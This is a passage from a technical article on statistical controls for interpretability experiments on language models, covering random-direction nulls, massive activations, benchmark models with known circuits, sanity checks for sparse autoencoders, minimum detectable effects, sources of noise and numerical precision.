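If activations vary equally in $D$ dimensions, a random direction has a typical score of about $\sqrt{k/D}$ on a subspace of $k$ dimensions. For $k=3$ and $D=4{,}096$, that is 0.03, so a true member of the subspace stands out. At the OLMo token, the participation ratio was 14.7, and using it as $D$ gives $\sqrt{3/14.7}=0.45$. The moral directions therefore scored about the same as a typical random direction. The 0.45 estimate assumes that the subspace lies within the few dimensions the activations use. The companion paper treated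 the 0.45, the 0.557 and a third null as independent estimates that agreed. Reblitz-Richardson later called the comparison only a consistency check, since 0.45 is a typical value and 0.557 is a 95th percentile.

The same kind of token was narrow in all four models tested, with participation ratios between 8.6 and 14.7. The tokens of the request itself had ratios from 27 to 97 in the three models with measurements. A fixed threshold is hard to apply, because a sample of $n$ texts can't give a ratio above $n-1$. Reblitz-Richardson used a threshold of 30, but with 64 samples some apparently healthy positions scored between 22 and 29. Shuffling each dimension's values across texts gives a better reference, which keeps the variances but destroys the correlations. The four narrow tokens had 4% to 8% of the participation ratio of their shuffled versions.

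A position with a low participation ratio can still pass the test. In GPT-OSS-20B, the moral directions scored 0.53 against a null of 0.48, although the participation ratio was only 8% of its shuffled reference. They barely passed, since the gap of 0.05 is no larger than the companion paper's margin. A low participation ratio is a reason to check the positive control, and the result of that control determines whether the position is usable.

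At narrow positions, Reblitz-Richardson recommends comparing two decision directions by cosine similarity instead of scoring them against a subspace. In OLMo, the refusal direction and the direction for moral judgment had a cosine of at most about 0.10, against a null of 0.41. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as active separation. The result rules out a strong overlap, but if 0.41 is the 95th percentile of random cosines, roughly a third of random pairs would also have a cosine below 0.10.

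### A null saturated by a few large dimensions

The null itself can also fail. In many language models, a few dimensions of the residual stream have values far larger than the rest, known as massive activations. Reblitz-Richardson found that they dominated the random directions in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

| Model | Largest dimension's share of variance | 95th percentile of random cosines | Participation ratio, raw | Participation ratio, standardized |
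|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4% | 0.26 | 43 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 0.995 | 1.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0.90 | 1.5 | 89 |

Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated dimensions, one with a standard deviation of 100 and the others with a standard deviation of 1. A random direction drawn with these standard deviations typically has a value near 100 or −100 in the large dimension, while the other 99 values have a combined length of about 10. Two such directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 or −0.99, however much their other values differ.

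Real similarities are impossible to recognize when the null distribution includes many cosines close to 1. In Qwen, directions from two different moral datasets had a cosine of 0.90, but the null's 95th percentile was 0.995, so even this high cosine was unremarkable.

The participation ratios suggest that the problem extends beyond one dimension. If a dimension with 59% of the variance were uncorrelated with all the others, the ratio could be as high as 2.9. A ratio of 1.0 requires nearly all the variance to lie along one direction, so other large dimensions are probably correlated with the largest one, unless the 59% and the 1.0 come from different samples.

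**Standardization.** Reblitz-Richardson's main fix is to standardize the activations so that every dimension has the same variance, then recompute the directions and the null. In the example above, this lowers the typical size of a random cosine from 0.99 to about 0.1. The means and standard deviations have to come from the same text format and token positions as the measurement. They should exclude "sink" tokens, which attract a lot of attention and often have massive activations.

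The repair also needs a test, because standardizing changes every direction. Reblitz-Richardson tested it on OLMo, where no single dimension dominates, and reached the same conclusion with and without standardization. A different conclusion would have suggested that standardizing was itself creating or hiding effects. This agreement is only partial evidence that the repair works on models that need it, because their activations are distributed differently.

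Another repair removes every dimension that holds more than 5% of the variance. The two repairs gave opposite answers when Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction with the moral subspace:

| Repair | Refusal direction | Control directions |
|---|---|---|
| Standardize every dimension | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Remove the largest dimensions | 0.21 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

After standardization, refusal seemed more closely related to morality than the controls were, but after removal it seemed less closely related than they were. The refusal score hardly differed between the two repairs, so the result depended on the control scores. The same disagreement appeared in Llama. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that the space was too degenerate for either repair to work and that the measurement needed a different text format or token position.

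Large dimensions don't dominate every position. At the control token before Llama's reply, standardization lowered the null only from 0.148 to 0.114. But measuring there could introduce a different problem, because OLMo's positive control failed at this kind of token. The researcher has to repeat both the null and the positive control whenever the measurement moves to a new position.

Standardization can also remove real structure, since a model may represent something important along a few high-variance directions. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) used participation ratios to count patterns in a table of how steering one behaviour affects others. The raw ratio was about 2.3, and removing the largest component raised it to between 6.5 and 6.6. The paper cautions that the raw ratio depends on both the number of patterns and differences in scale, so it compares each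 standardized result with shuffled tables standardized the same way.

### What a random control has to match

In a steering experiment by Reblitz-Richardson, the direction under study reversed none of a model's replies, while random directions of the same length reversed many.

As in the erasure experiments, a random subspace should also carry a similar share of the activations to the subspace being tested, but the control in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) did not. The experiment also used the same random subspace in all three training runs, so the runs show how much training varies but not how much the result depends on the choice of random subspace.

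The participation ratio, which estimates how many directions a gradient is spread across, helps explain how many random subspaces a null needs. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* reports a median of about 85 for the loss gradients of Pythia-410M, in a space of 1,024 dimensions. A random subspace contains its proportional share of the gradient on average, but any single one may contain much more or less, especially when the gradient is concentrated in fewer directions. A null based on only one draw can therefore be misleading.

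### Models built around a known circuit

A stricter positive control is a model whose algorithm the researcher already knows. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language designed to describe what transformers can compute. The compiler turns operations on individual tokens into MLPs and operations that move information between tokens into attention heads.

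One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". The compiled model alternates between two attention layers and two MLPs:

1. The first attention layer does nothing.
2. The first MLP marks each token as "x" or not.
3. The second attention layer averages these marks over all tokens so far.
4. The second MLP does nothing.

An ablation method should find no effect for the two idle layers and a large effect for the other two, so one model provides both a negative and a positive control. A probe for the marks can't outperform a baseline that uses only the token's identity here, because the identity already gives the answer.

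Unlike ordinary models, compiled models have mostly zero weights, separate dimensions for each variable, and no normalization. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The counting model worked as well with 6 dimensions as with its original 14. A compressed sorting model also gave almost perfect answers, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single number rather than giving each position its own dimension. The original program no longer described the model exactly, so the researchers no longer knew exactly how the model worked.

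In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train new transformers to follow known circuits. The collection has 86 small models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for the indirect object task. Fifty-nine of the programs come from *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024), a set of 121 programs written by people and language models and then checked by people.

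During training, the InterpBench method replaces one of the program's variables with its value from another input and makes the same replacement in the corresponding part of the transformer. The loss penalizes the transformer if its answer then differs from the program's. It also penalizes any change in the answer when the method replaces a component outside the intended circuit. Without this second penalty, these components often affected the answer.

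The 16 main models passed both tests on all validation examples. When the team replaced components with their averages, only those in the circuit affected the model's output. When they set components to zero, some outside the circuit also affected it. This may be another sign that zero ablation is unreliable, or the models may not follow the intended circuits exactly. The correct circuit is therefore most certain for the kind of replacement used in training.

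How the test models are trained can also affect which instruments seem to work. Attribution patching did poorly on InterpBench, while integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC, a slower method that tests connections by intervening on them. The benchmark's researchers found very small gradients in its models and suggested that training to perfect scores may be the cause. A researcher might therefore reject attribution patching because of a gradient saturation problem that is less severe in ordinary models.

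### From built models to trained ones

Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues make the stronger claim that a method that can't find accurate circuits in their small models won't give faithful results in state-of-the-art language models. Results from *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), cast doubt on this claim.

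MIB tests methods on the indirect object task, using both a model built with a known circuit, following the InterpBench approach, and trained models that do the same task. On the built model, MIB uses AUROC to measure how well a method ranks the true connections above the others. Nobody knows the true circuit in the trained models, so MIB keeps only the connections that a method ranks highest, replaces the rest with their values from another prompt, and measures how closely the resulting logit margin matches the full model's. It repeats this at ten circuit sizes and reports the average distance from the full model, where 0 is the best score.

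| Method | Built model (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen2.5-0.5B (lower is better) | Llama-3.1-8B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

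A method's performance on a built model doesn't always predict its performance on a trained one. Patching each connection did worse than a random ranking on the built model but had the best score on GPT-2 small. Information flow routes, which compare what one component writes with what another reads, found many of the true connections in the built model but did worse than random on Llama.

These comparisons have limits. The table includes only one built model, and the team patched individual connections on fewer examples because the method is slow. The two scores also measure different things, since a set of connections can reproduce a model's behaviour without being the circuit the model normally uses. Still, both gradient methods did well in every column, so the results on the built model had some relevance.

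MIB's other track tests whether methods can find a particular variable in a trained model. In one task, the variable records whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. On Gemma 2 2B, every method performed at chance. The methods may have missed the variable, or Gemma may add numbers without it. If the methods also performed at chance on a compiled addition program known to use a carry variable, that would clearly count against them.

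A model built with a known mechanism is most useful for finding mistakes in an instrument before researchers use it elsewhere. For example, a hook that removes the wrong values should fail in the built model, regardless of the size of the model to be studied next. To show that the instrument works at a particular size and checkpoint, researchers also need a positive control in that trained model, such as a signal of known strength added to the activations or a component whose effect other methods have established. An added signal gives a more certain answer, but it may be easier to detect than anything the model learned.

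### Sparse autoencoders on random weights

Researchers can make a negative control by replacing a trained model's weights with random ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on versions of these models with random weights, and on Pythia's untrained step 0 checkpoints.

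A common way to judge an SAE is to ask a language model to describe each feature from examples of text that activate it. A language model then uses the description to predict which tokens activate the feature. High accuracy suggests that the feature has a clear meaning. In Pythia-6.9B, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained model. The gap was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M, so the score distinguished trained models from random ones better there.

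Heap and colleagues also gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. Features from this version scored near chance, so the test can detect meaningless features, but it failed to detect that a model with random weights had learned nothing. In such a model, a word such as "river" still has the same embedding whenever it occurs, so an SAE can find a feature for "river" that is easy to describe.

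Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across different tokens. In the trained models, this spread increased in later layers, which suggests more abstract features, while features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The team claims only that high average description scores don't prove that SAEs have found learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them.

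The choice of random model also affects the comparison. On several measures, random models whose weights matched the trained weights in average size and spread were closer to the trained models than the step 0 checkpoints were. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because the scale of the weights changes during training. A step 0 checkpoint is convenient, but it differs from a trained model in the scale of its weights as well as in what it has learned.

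Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran both positive and negative controls. For the positive control, they generated activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs recovered mainly the most common directions. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them.

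The negative control used SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts held at or near random values. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs scored almost as high as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.88 against 0.90) and matched them on causal editing, which tests whether changing features can alter one fact about a city without altering others.

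However, this version is not fully random, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6 ($0.8^2+0.6^2=1$). When the directions were fixed at their random starting values, one type of SAE explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% after ordinary training. Causal editing scores also distinguished fully random directions from learned ones in another type of SAE, at 0.57 to 0.62 for the random directions and about 0.72 to 0.74 for the learned ones.

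A test that predicted concepts such as sentiment from one selected feature did not distinguish SAEs with learned directions from SAEs with fixed ones. At one setting, both reached an accuracy of 0.70. The Gemma SAEs had 73,728 features each, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that with so many, some will match a concept by chance.

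## Measuring the smallest detectable effect and recording it

A positive control shows that a method can detect one known effect, but it doesn't show how small an effect the method can detect. Researchers can estimate this limit from the results on random directions or components and the variation of the effect across prompts, which are data they usually already have.

### Turning null results into a noise floor

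Xun steered Pythia models along the direction a probe had found, then along random directions of the same length at the same layer. For each combination of model, checkpoint and task, Xun recorded the median absolute effect of steering along the random directions as the noise floor.

Requiring an effect to exceed the median absolute effect of random edits is a lenient standard, because half of all random edits meet it by definition. If the null distribution is normal and centred on zero, this median is about 0.67 standard deviations. Only about 5% of random edits have an absolute effect above two standard deviations, which is about three times the median.

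Suppose the effects of random edits have a standard deviation of 0.010. The floor, which is the median size of those effects, is then 0.0067. An effect of 0.012 is well above the floor, but 23% of random edits have an effect at least that large. Xun used the median only to mark effects as unresolved, and required two standard deviations before counting an effect as significant.

The factor of three is wrong if the null distribution is not centred on zero. Almost any ablation does some damage, so random ablations might lower a score by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Three times the median would put the smallest detectable effect at 0.15, even though an effect of 0.08 is three standard deviations above the null's mean. If a few random draws have very large effects, it is safer to use the null's 95th percentile. This requires more draws, because with only 20 the percentile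 depends on the largest one or two. With 200, ten draws lie above it.

### Calculating the minimum detectable effect

Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the minimum detectable effect comes from the same calculation in reverse, where the researcher fixes the power and solves for the effect size. The minimum detectable effect is a convenient way to state an instrument's resolution in a cell.

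Suppose a researcher ablates a component on $n$ independent prompts and averages the change in the read-out. If the change has a standard deviation of $s$ across prompts, the average has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. At the 5% level, the researcher reports an effect if the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is $\delta$, repeated experiments would give averages scattered around $\delta$, and 80% of them would be above $\delta$ minus 0.84 standard errors. For 80% power, that point has to lie at the threshold:

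$$\delta-0.84\frac{s}{\sqrt n}=1.96\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{MDE}\approx 2.8\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

With $s=0.05$ and $n=100$, the minimum detectable effect is 0.014. Halving it to 0.007 takes 400 prompts.

An effect smaller than the minimum detectable effect can still turn out significant. The significance threshold in this example is 0.0098, and an experiment would detect a true effect of exactly that size about half the time. The minimum detectable effect describes what the experiment could reliably find, so a confidence interval is also worth reporting to show what it did find.

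For accuracies, the spread follows from the accuracy itself. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of whether emotional narratives influence language models' decisions, uses this formula for comparing two separate groups of $n$ trials with an average rate of $p$:

$$\mathrm{MDE}=2.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 20 repetitions per condition, the study could reliably detect only differences of more than 40 percentage points. For two probes with about 80% accuracy, each tested on its own set of 200 sentences, the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of 11 points. Testing both probes on the same sentences makes this minimum much smaller, because only the sentences on which they differ add noise. If they differ on 5% of the sentences, it is about 4 points.

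**Repeated samples.** Some read-outs, such as a refusal rate, come from randomly sampled replies. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an example by Miller (2024) in which sampling more replies per question lowered the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. Extra replies reduce only the noise within each question, so lowering the minimum further eventually requires more questions.

A researcher who tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at the 5% level should expect about seven false positives. The sample-size formula in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 144 tests, the significance threshold rises from 1.96 to about 3.58 standard errors, and the multiplier for the minimum detectable effect rises from 2.8 to 4.4. This raises the minimum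 detectable effect in the first example from 0.014 to 0.022, and getting it back to 0.014 takes about 250 prompts.

The calculation also assumes that prompts are independent, but researchers often write many prompts from a few templates. If 100 prompts come from 10 templates and the effects within a template have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 prompts provide only as much information as about 18 independent ones. This raises the minimum detectable effect from 0.014 to 0.033.

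*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a study of models that recognize the intentions of drones, used 22 groups of eight related examples. It reports a correlation of 0.08, but the test's minimum detectable correlation was about 0.60, so the result gives little information about weaker correlations. In simulations at one strict significance level, a test that accounted for the groups had almost no chance of detecting a correlation of 0.45. A t-test that treated the groups' results as independent detected a planted correlation of that size 58% of the time. The power calculation therefore has to use the same test as the final analysis.

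### When more data cannot help

More prompts reduce the error in each average, but random directions can also have small real effects, which do not shrink. If $e=s/\sqrt n$ is the standard error and $s_{\text{dir}}$ is the spread of the random directions' real effects, then with independent errors

$$\mathrm{MDE}\approx1.96\sqrt{e^2+s_{\text{dir}}^2}+0.84\,e$$

With $e=0.005$ and $s_{\text{dir}}=0.004$, the smallest detectable effect is 0.017. Using four times as many prompts lowers it only to 0.011, and no number of prompts can lower it below 0.008. A smaller effect might be real, but many random directions produce effects at least as large.

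Reblitz-Richardson recommends calculating the minimum detectable effect from the variation in saved results before using computing time. In one case, this calculation showed that a larger experiment would have been futile. The experiment on Llama-3.1-8B compared ratios whose denominator was the effect of a full activation patch on refusal, and refusal was already near its ceiling. The confidence interval for the comparison ran from −2.3 to 4.9.

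When the denominator is this close to zero, a small error can reverse the sign of the ratio. If the numerator is 0.02, a denominator of 0.01 gives a ratio of 2, and a denominator of −0.01 gives −2. More data would bring the estimated denominator closer to its true value, but that value is also close to zero. Llama's refusal shifts have a standard deviation of 0.31, so just showing that a mean shift of 0.029 differs from zero would take about 900 pairs of requests. The corresponding experiment on OLMo used 23 pairs, so the Llama cell was out of range.

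With very few trials, the normal approximation behind the factor of 2.8 also breaks down. When excusing text reversed 0 of 7 refusals in GPT-OSS-20B, the rule of three ($3/n$) gave an upper limit of 0.43. The exact one-sided 95% limit is the rate at which seven failures in a row would have a probability of 5%:

$$(1-p)^7=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/7}\approx0.35$$

The rule of three approximates this formula for large samples, but its estimate for 0 of 7 is noticeably too high. The test was weak, because seven trials have at least an 80% chance of showing one or more events only if the true rate is 21% or more.

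A minimum detectable effect is also a poor test of whether two results differ. If it is 0.014, effects of 0.013 and 0.015 fall on opposite sides of it but may not differ. Using 11 pairs of requests, Reblitz-Richardson mistakenly treated two patches as different because only one exceeded its minimum detectable effect. A later analysis with 23 pairs compared the sizes directly. A patch restricted to the moral subspace shifted refusal by −0.028, about a third of the full patch's −0.083, which is a difference of degree. To claim that two effects differ, a researcher needs a confidence interval for the difference.

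### Sources of variation

A standard error measures only the variation that the researcher allowed to occur. If an experiment uses many prompts but one probe and one trained model, its error bars include only differences between prompts. When the sources are independent, their variances add:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{s_{\text{prompt}}^2}{n}+\frac{s_{\text{probe}}^2}{q}+\frac{s_{\text{run}}^2}{k}$$

for $n$ prompts, $q$ probe seeds and $k$ training runs. Suppose the three standard deviations are 0.05, 0.004 and 0.010, and the researcher uses 100 prompts, four probe seeds and one training run. The standard error is then 0.011, compared with 0.005 from the prompts alone, and the minimum detectable effect is 0.032. Even 10,000 prompts would lower it only to 0.029, because one training run supplies most of the noise.

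Which terms belong in the sum depends on the claim. Someone describing one published checkpoint can leave out the variation between training runs, but someone making a claim about how models of that size develop has to include it. Estimating that variation requires at least two runs.

### Run-to-run noise after fine-tuning

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this variation for fine-tuning in their preprint *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They tested whether a fine-tuned model differs more from its base model than two repeats of the same fine-tuning differ from each other. Most of the evidence comes from Qwen3-1.7B.

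They used a sparse autoencoder to find pairs of features, one at an earlier layer and one at a later layer, that tend to be active together, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two models is the number of links that only one of them has, divided by the number that at least one has. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example answers, with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

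| Fine-tuning | Distance between repeats | Distance from base | Runs further from base than any two repeats are from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
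| GRPO | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

Repeats of SFT differed from each other by more than half as much as they differed from the base model. A researcher comparing the base model with a single fine-tuned model would therefore attribute too much of the difference to the training method. The change from SFT was still clearly larger than the noise, but the change from GRPO was not. GRPO did teach the model its task, raising accuracy on 100 test items by 36 percentage points. An internal change may therefore have gone undetected, especially as the team measured the links on general text instead of on the task.

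The number of repeats limits how strong the evidence can be. Under the null hypothesis that the base model is no different from another repeat, it would be the odd one out among $k+1$ models with a probability of at most $1/(k+1)$. Four repeats can therefore give a p-value no lower than 0.2, however large the measured difference, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 repeats. The team later ran 20 repeats of SFT, and all of them were outside the noise. Treating the base as another repeat is a simplification, because every run starts from the base.

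Chen and colleagues also withdrew one of their findings. DPO had seemed to change the model more with longer training, as the number of runs outside the noise rose from 0 to 2 to all four. But they had built many of the graphs of links on a different type of GPU from the one used for the base model's graph. Rebuilding a graph on another type of GPU changed it about as much as repeating the training did, and the trend disappeared when they used one type throughout.

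Rounding can also make the noise look too small. The team recorded an alternative measure of similarity in steps of 0.0001, and it took only three distinct values across 15 pairs of runs. Its standard deviation was 0.00005, half that step. Almost any difference looks significant when divided by such a small standard deviation. The team now uses a measure only if its standard deviation between repeats is larger than its recording step.

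### Pipeline choices in feature-explanation scores

Even with fixed weights, a score can depend on how it is measured. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied the scores that language models give to automatic explanations of sparse-autoencoder features. They varied the text collection, the random choice of examples, the model that writes the explanation, and the explanation's wording.

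For each choice, they calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means that repeats agree perfectly about each feature, and a value near 0 means that they hardly agree at all. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
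| Random examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Explaining model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

In simulation, the scoring model predicts how strongly each token activates the feature, and in detection, it picks out the texts that activate it. Fuzzing tests whether marked tokens match the description, and purity measures whether strong activations occur only with the described concept. Drawing new random examples from the same collection reordered the features almost completely on two of the four scores. On three of the four, the ten best features from two draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance, or less.

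The random examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, compared with less than 7% for the type of autoencoder. These percentages overstate the problem if you only compare averages, because noise in individual features largely cancels over a few hundred of them, though a change that affects all features doesn't. Average simulation scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four text collections. Some of this variation may be real, since a feature for computer code has little to respond to in an encyclopedia, but agreement was also poor between two collections of general web text.

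Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several random draws and distrusting a score with an intraclass correlation below 0.5. They tested one layer in each of two models, using one fixed scoring model.

Circuit discovery methods can also score equally while finding different circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) compared circuits found with three variants of attribution patching. On one task, the circuits contained 23, 17 and 10 connections and all had an error rate of 0.20, but their overlaps with a median circuit were 0.42, 0.10 and 0.09.

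### Numerical precision

Computers store activations and logits with limited precision. The formats float32, float16 and bfloat16 keep 23, 10 and 7 binary digits after the leading 1, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Between 1,024 and 2,048, the gap is about 0.0001 in float32, 1 in float16 and 8 in bfloat16.

Rounding in bfloat16 can ruin a logit margin in Pythia-70M. According to *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the model's logits share a large offset and have a median of 1,061, while the top two typically differ by only 0.73. The offset doesn't affect the softmax, but it makes the logits so large that bfloat16 has too few digits to store the difference. The model's loss rises from 4.55 nats in float32 to 6.68 in bfloat16. With bfloat16 weights and float32 arithmetic it is 4.56, so the problem comes from the arithmetic rather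 than the weights. A researcher comparing Pythia sizes in bfloat16 could mistake the resulting error for a property of small models.

Coarse formats can also hide noise. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), about half of the small numerical disturbances in the logits were exactly zero in both 16-bit formats because they were smaller than one step. A noise floor based on the median could then be zero even for a noisy instrument. In other cases, rounding inflates the measurement. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, one measure of activation differences shrank to between 14% and 23% of its bfloat16 value in float32, so most of the original reading was rounding error. Comparisons between paired conditions remained valid because the rounding error was the same in both and cancelled.

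Ordinary probes are much more robust. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, then changed the number format and the batch size (the number of texts processed together). When probes read the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of their predictions changed, and accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points.

The results were worse for text that the models generated. Rounding sometimes changed which token a model produced, and the two runs then continued with different text. Where this happened, 12.9% of the probes' classifications changed, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% where the tokens matched, so most of the noise came from differences in the text. Researchers can avoid this by saving the generated text once and feeding the same tokens to the model in every condition.

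Behavioural verdicts can be more sensitive to numerical format. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compared verdicts on whole episodes. The bfloat16 verdicts agreed with the float32 verdicts in 88.4% of cases, and the float16 verdicts agreed with them in 89.6%. A difference of five percentage points between two conditions could therefore be an artefact if the conditions used different formats.

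Khatri also retrained all the probes with the same random seed and got identical scores. This confirms that the code is deterministic, but not that another seed would give the same result. Khatri did not measure the variation between seeds, which requires training several probes with different seeds.

### Calibrated concept profiles

Some papers state an instrument's resolution as part of the method. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) measures how individual neurons respond to elements of Python. It is a single-author preprint on one model, OpenCoder-1.5B, at 59 trained checkpoints and two untrained versions.

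To measure the response to a `for` loop, Wilam generates three sets of prompts. Set A contains `for` loops. Set B contains the word "for" in other roles, such as inside a comment. Set C is ordinary code, from which Wilam calculates each neuron's usual average $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ at that kind of position. The method expresses each activation $x$ as

$$z=\frac{x-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

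and subtracts the average $z$ over set B from the average over set A. The result is a profile with one number for each of the model's 147,456 neurons. A value of 2 means that the neuron responds to the loop by two of its usual standard deviations more than to the word alone.

Wilam then draws sets A and B a second time, with the same basic code patterns but different names and surroundings. The distance between the two resulting profiles is the noise unit:

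$$d=\sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of the profiles. The median similarity was 0.986, which gives a distance of 0.17. Before reading any profile, Wilam runs nine checks. Two of them are pass-or-fail tests for a profile in data that should have none, made by shuffling the labels of sets A and B or by splitting one set in half. The other seven show which comparisons are safe.

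The profile of a typical Python element changed by 8.56 noise units between the first two checkpoints, which were 1,000 training steps apart. Later in training, it changed by 3.56 units over 1,000 steps, so the profiles can date a change to within 1,000 steps, the closest spacing of the checkpoints. The Python value `None` was an exception. It changed by less than one unit between two pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, so the method can't date a change within those intervals. Linear probes on the same data reached a median accuracy of 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint, which left almost no room to show later changes.

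The noise unit is also a lenient standard. It comes from a single pair of draws, and two profiles would typically differ by about one unit even if nothing had changed. Both draws also share their basic code patterns, so Wilam calculates confidence intervals by resampling the patterns. Changing the weights given to the kinds of surrounding code moved the profiles by a median of 2.34 units, more than the noise, so comparisons are reliable only between profiles measured with the same mixture of prompts.

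A change in the units can also look like a change in the model. During training, the response in standardized units rose for 144 of 169 Python elements, while the raw response fell for 148. The neurons' usual spread had shrunk, so a smaller raw response equaled more standard deviations. Wilam therefore reports response size in raw units.

### A record for each measurement

To judge a null result, a reader needs the details of the cell it comes from. The following record, with invented values, contains what is needed to check the four conditions for validity.

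| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Cell | Pythia-1B, step 16,000, agreement of subject and verb |
| Weights | SHA-256 of the loaded weights begins 7c41e0; float32 |
| Site and intervention | Residual stream after block 9, at the subject; probe direction removed and confirmed absent |
| Read-out and position in its range | Logit margin between the right and wrong verb; median 1.8, accuracy 81%, so it can move both ways |
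| Sources of variation | 400 unrelated sentences, one probe seed, one training run |
| Null | 200 random directions with matched variance; mean 0.000, standard deviation 0.0125 |
| Noise floor | Median absolute change 0.008; 95th percentile 0.025 |
| Minimum detectable effect | 0.033, for an effect sought of 0.10 |
| Positive control | Activations from a sentence with the opposite number lower the margin by 2.9 |
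| Result | −0.012 (95% interval from −0.032 to 0.008) |
| Verdict | Valid; no effect of 0.10 found |

The minimum detectable effect combines a standard error of 0.010 from the sentences with a spread of 0.0075 between the random directions. The positive control is about 30 times as large as the effect sought, so detecting it would, on its own, be little evidence that the method can detect the smaller effect. The test used one probe seed and one training run, so the result applies only to this direction in this checkpoint.

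If the effect varied five times as much between sentences at another checkpoint, the standard error would be 0.05 and the minimum detectable effect at least 0.14. The same result of −0.012 would leave that cell unresolved, because the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.10. Around 1,600 sentences would be enough to resolve it.

Xun's noise floor was about eight times as high in Pythia-12B as in Pythia-160M, so a single figure averaged over model sizes would be too strict for the small model and too lenient for the large one. The smallest detectable effect can also differ between two outcomes of the same patch. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiment on OLMo, it was 0.0238 for refusal and 0.0086 for moral judgement, so a shift of 0.015 would be detectable only for moral judgement.

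Researchers should also save the result for every prompt and every random direction. Someone interested in a smaller effect can then recalculate the verdict without running the model again.

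## Comparing measurements across model sizes and checkpoints

A method can be valid at two combinations of model size and checkpoint and still give numbers that aren't comparable. For example, a change in the scale of the activations made the noise tolerance of Reblitz-Richardson's moral probes appear to fall from 18.3 to 4.7 after their accuracy had saturated. Reblitz-Richardson withdrew the claim that it had fallen. Logit margins can mislead in the same way when the scale of the logits changes.

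### Frozen and refitted instruments

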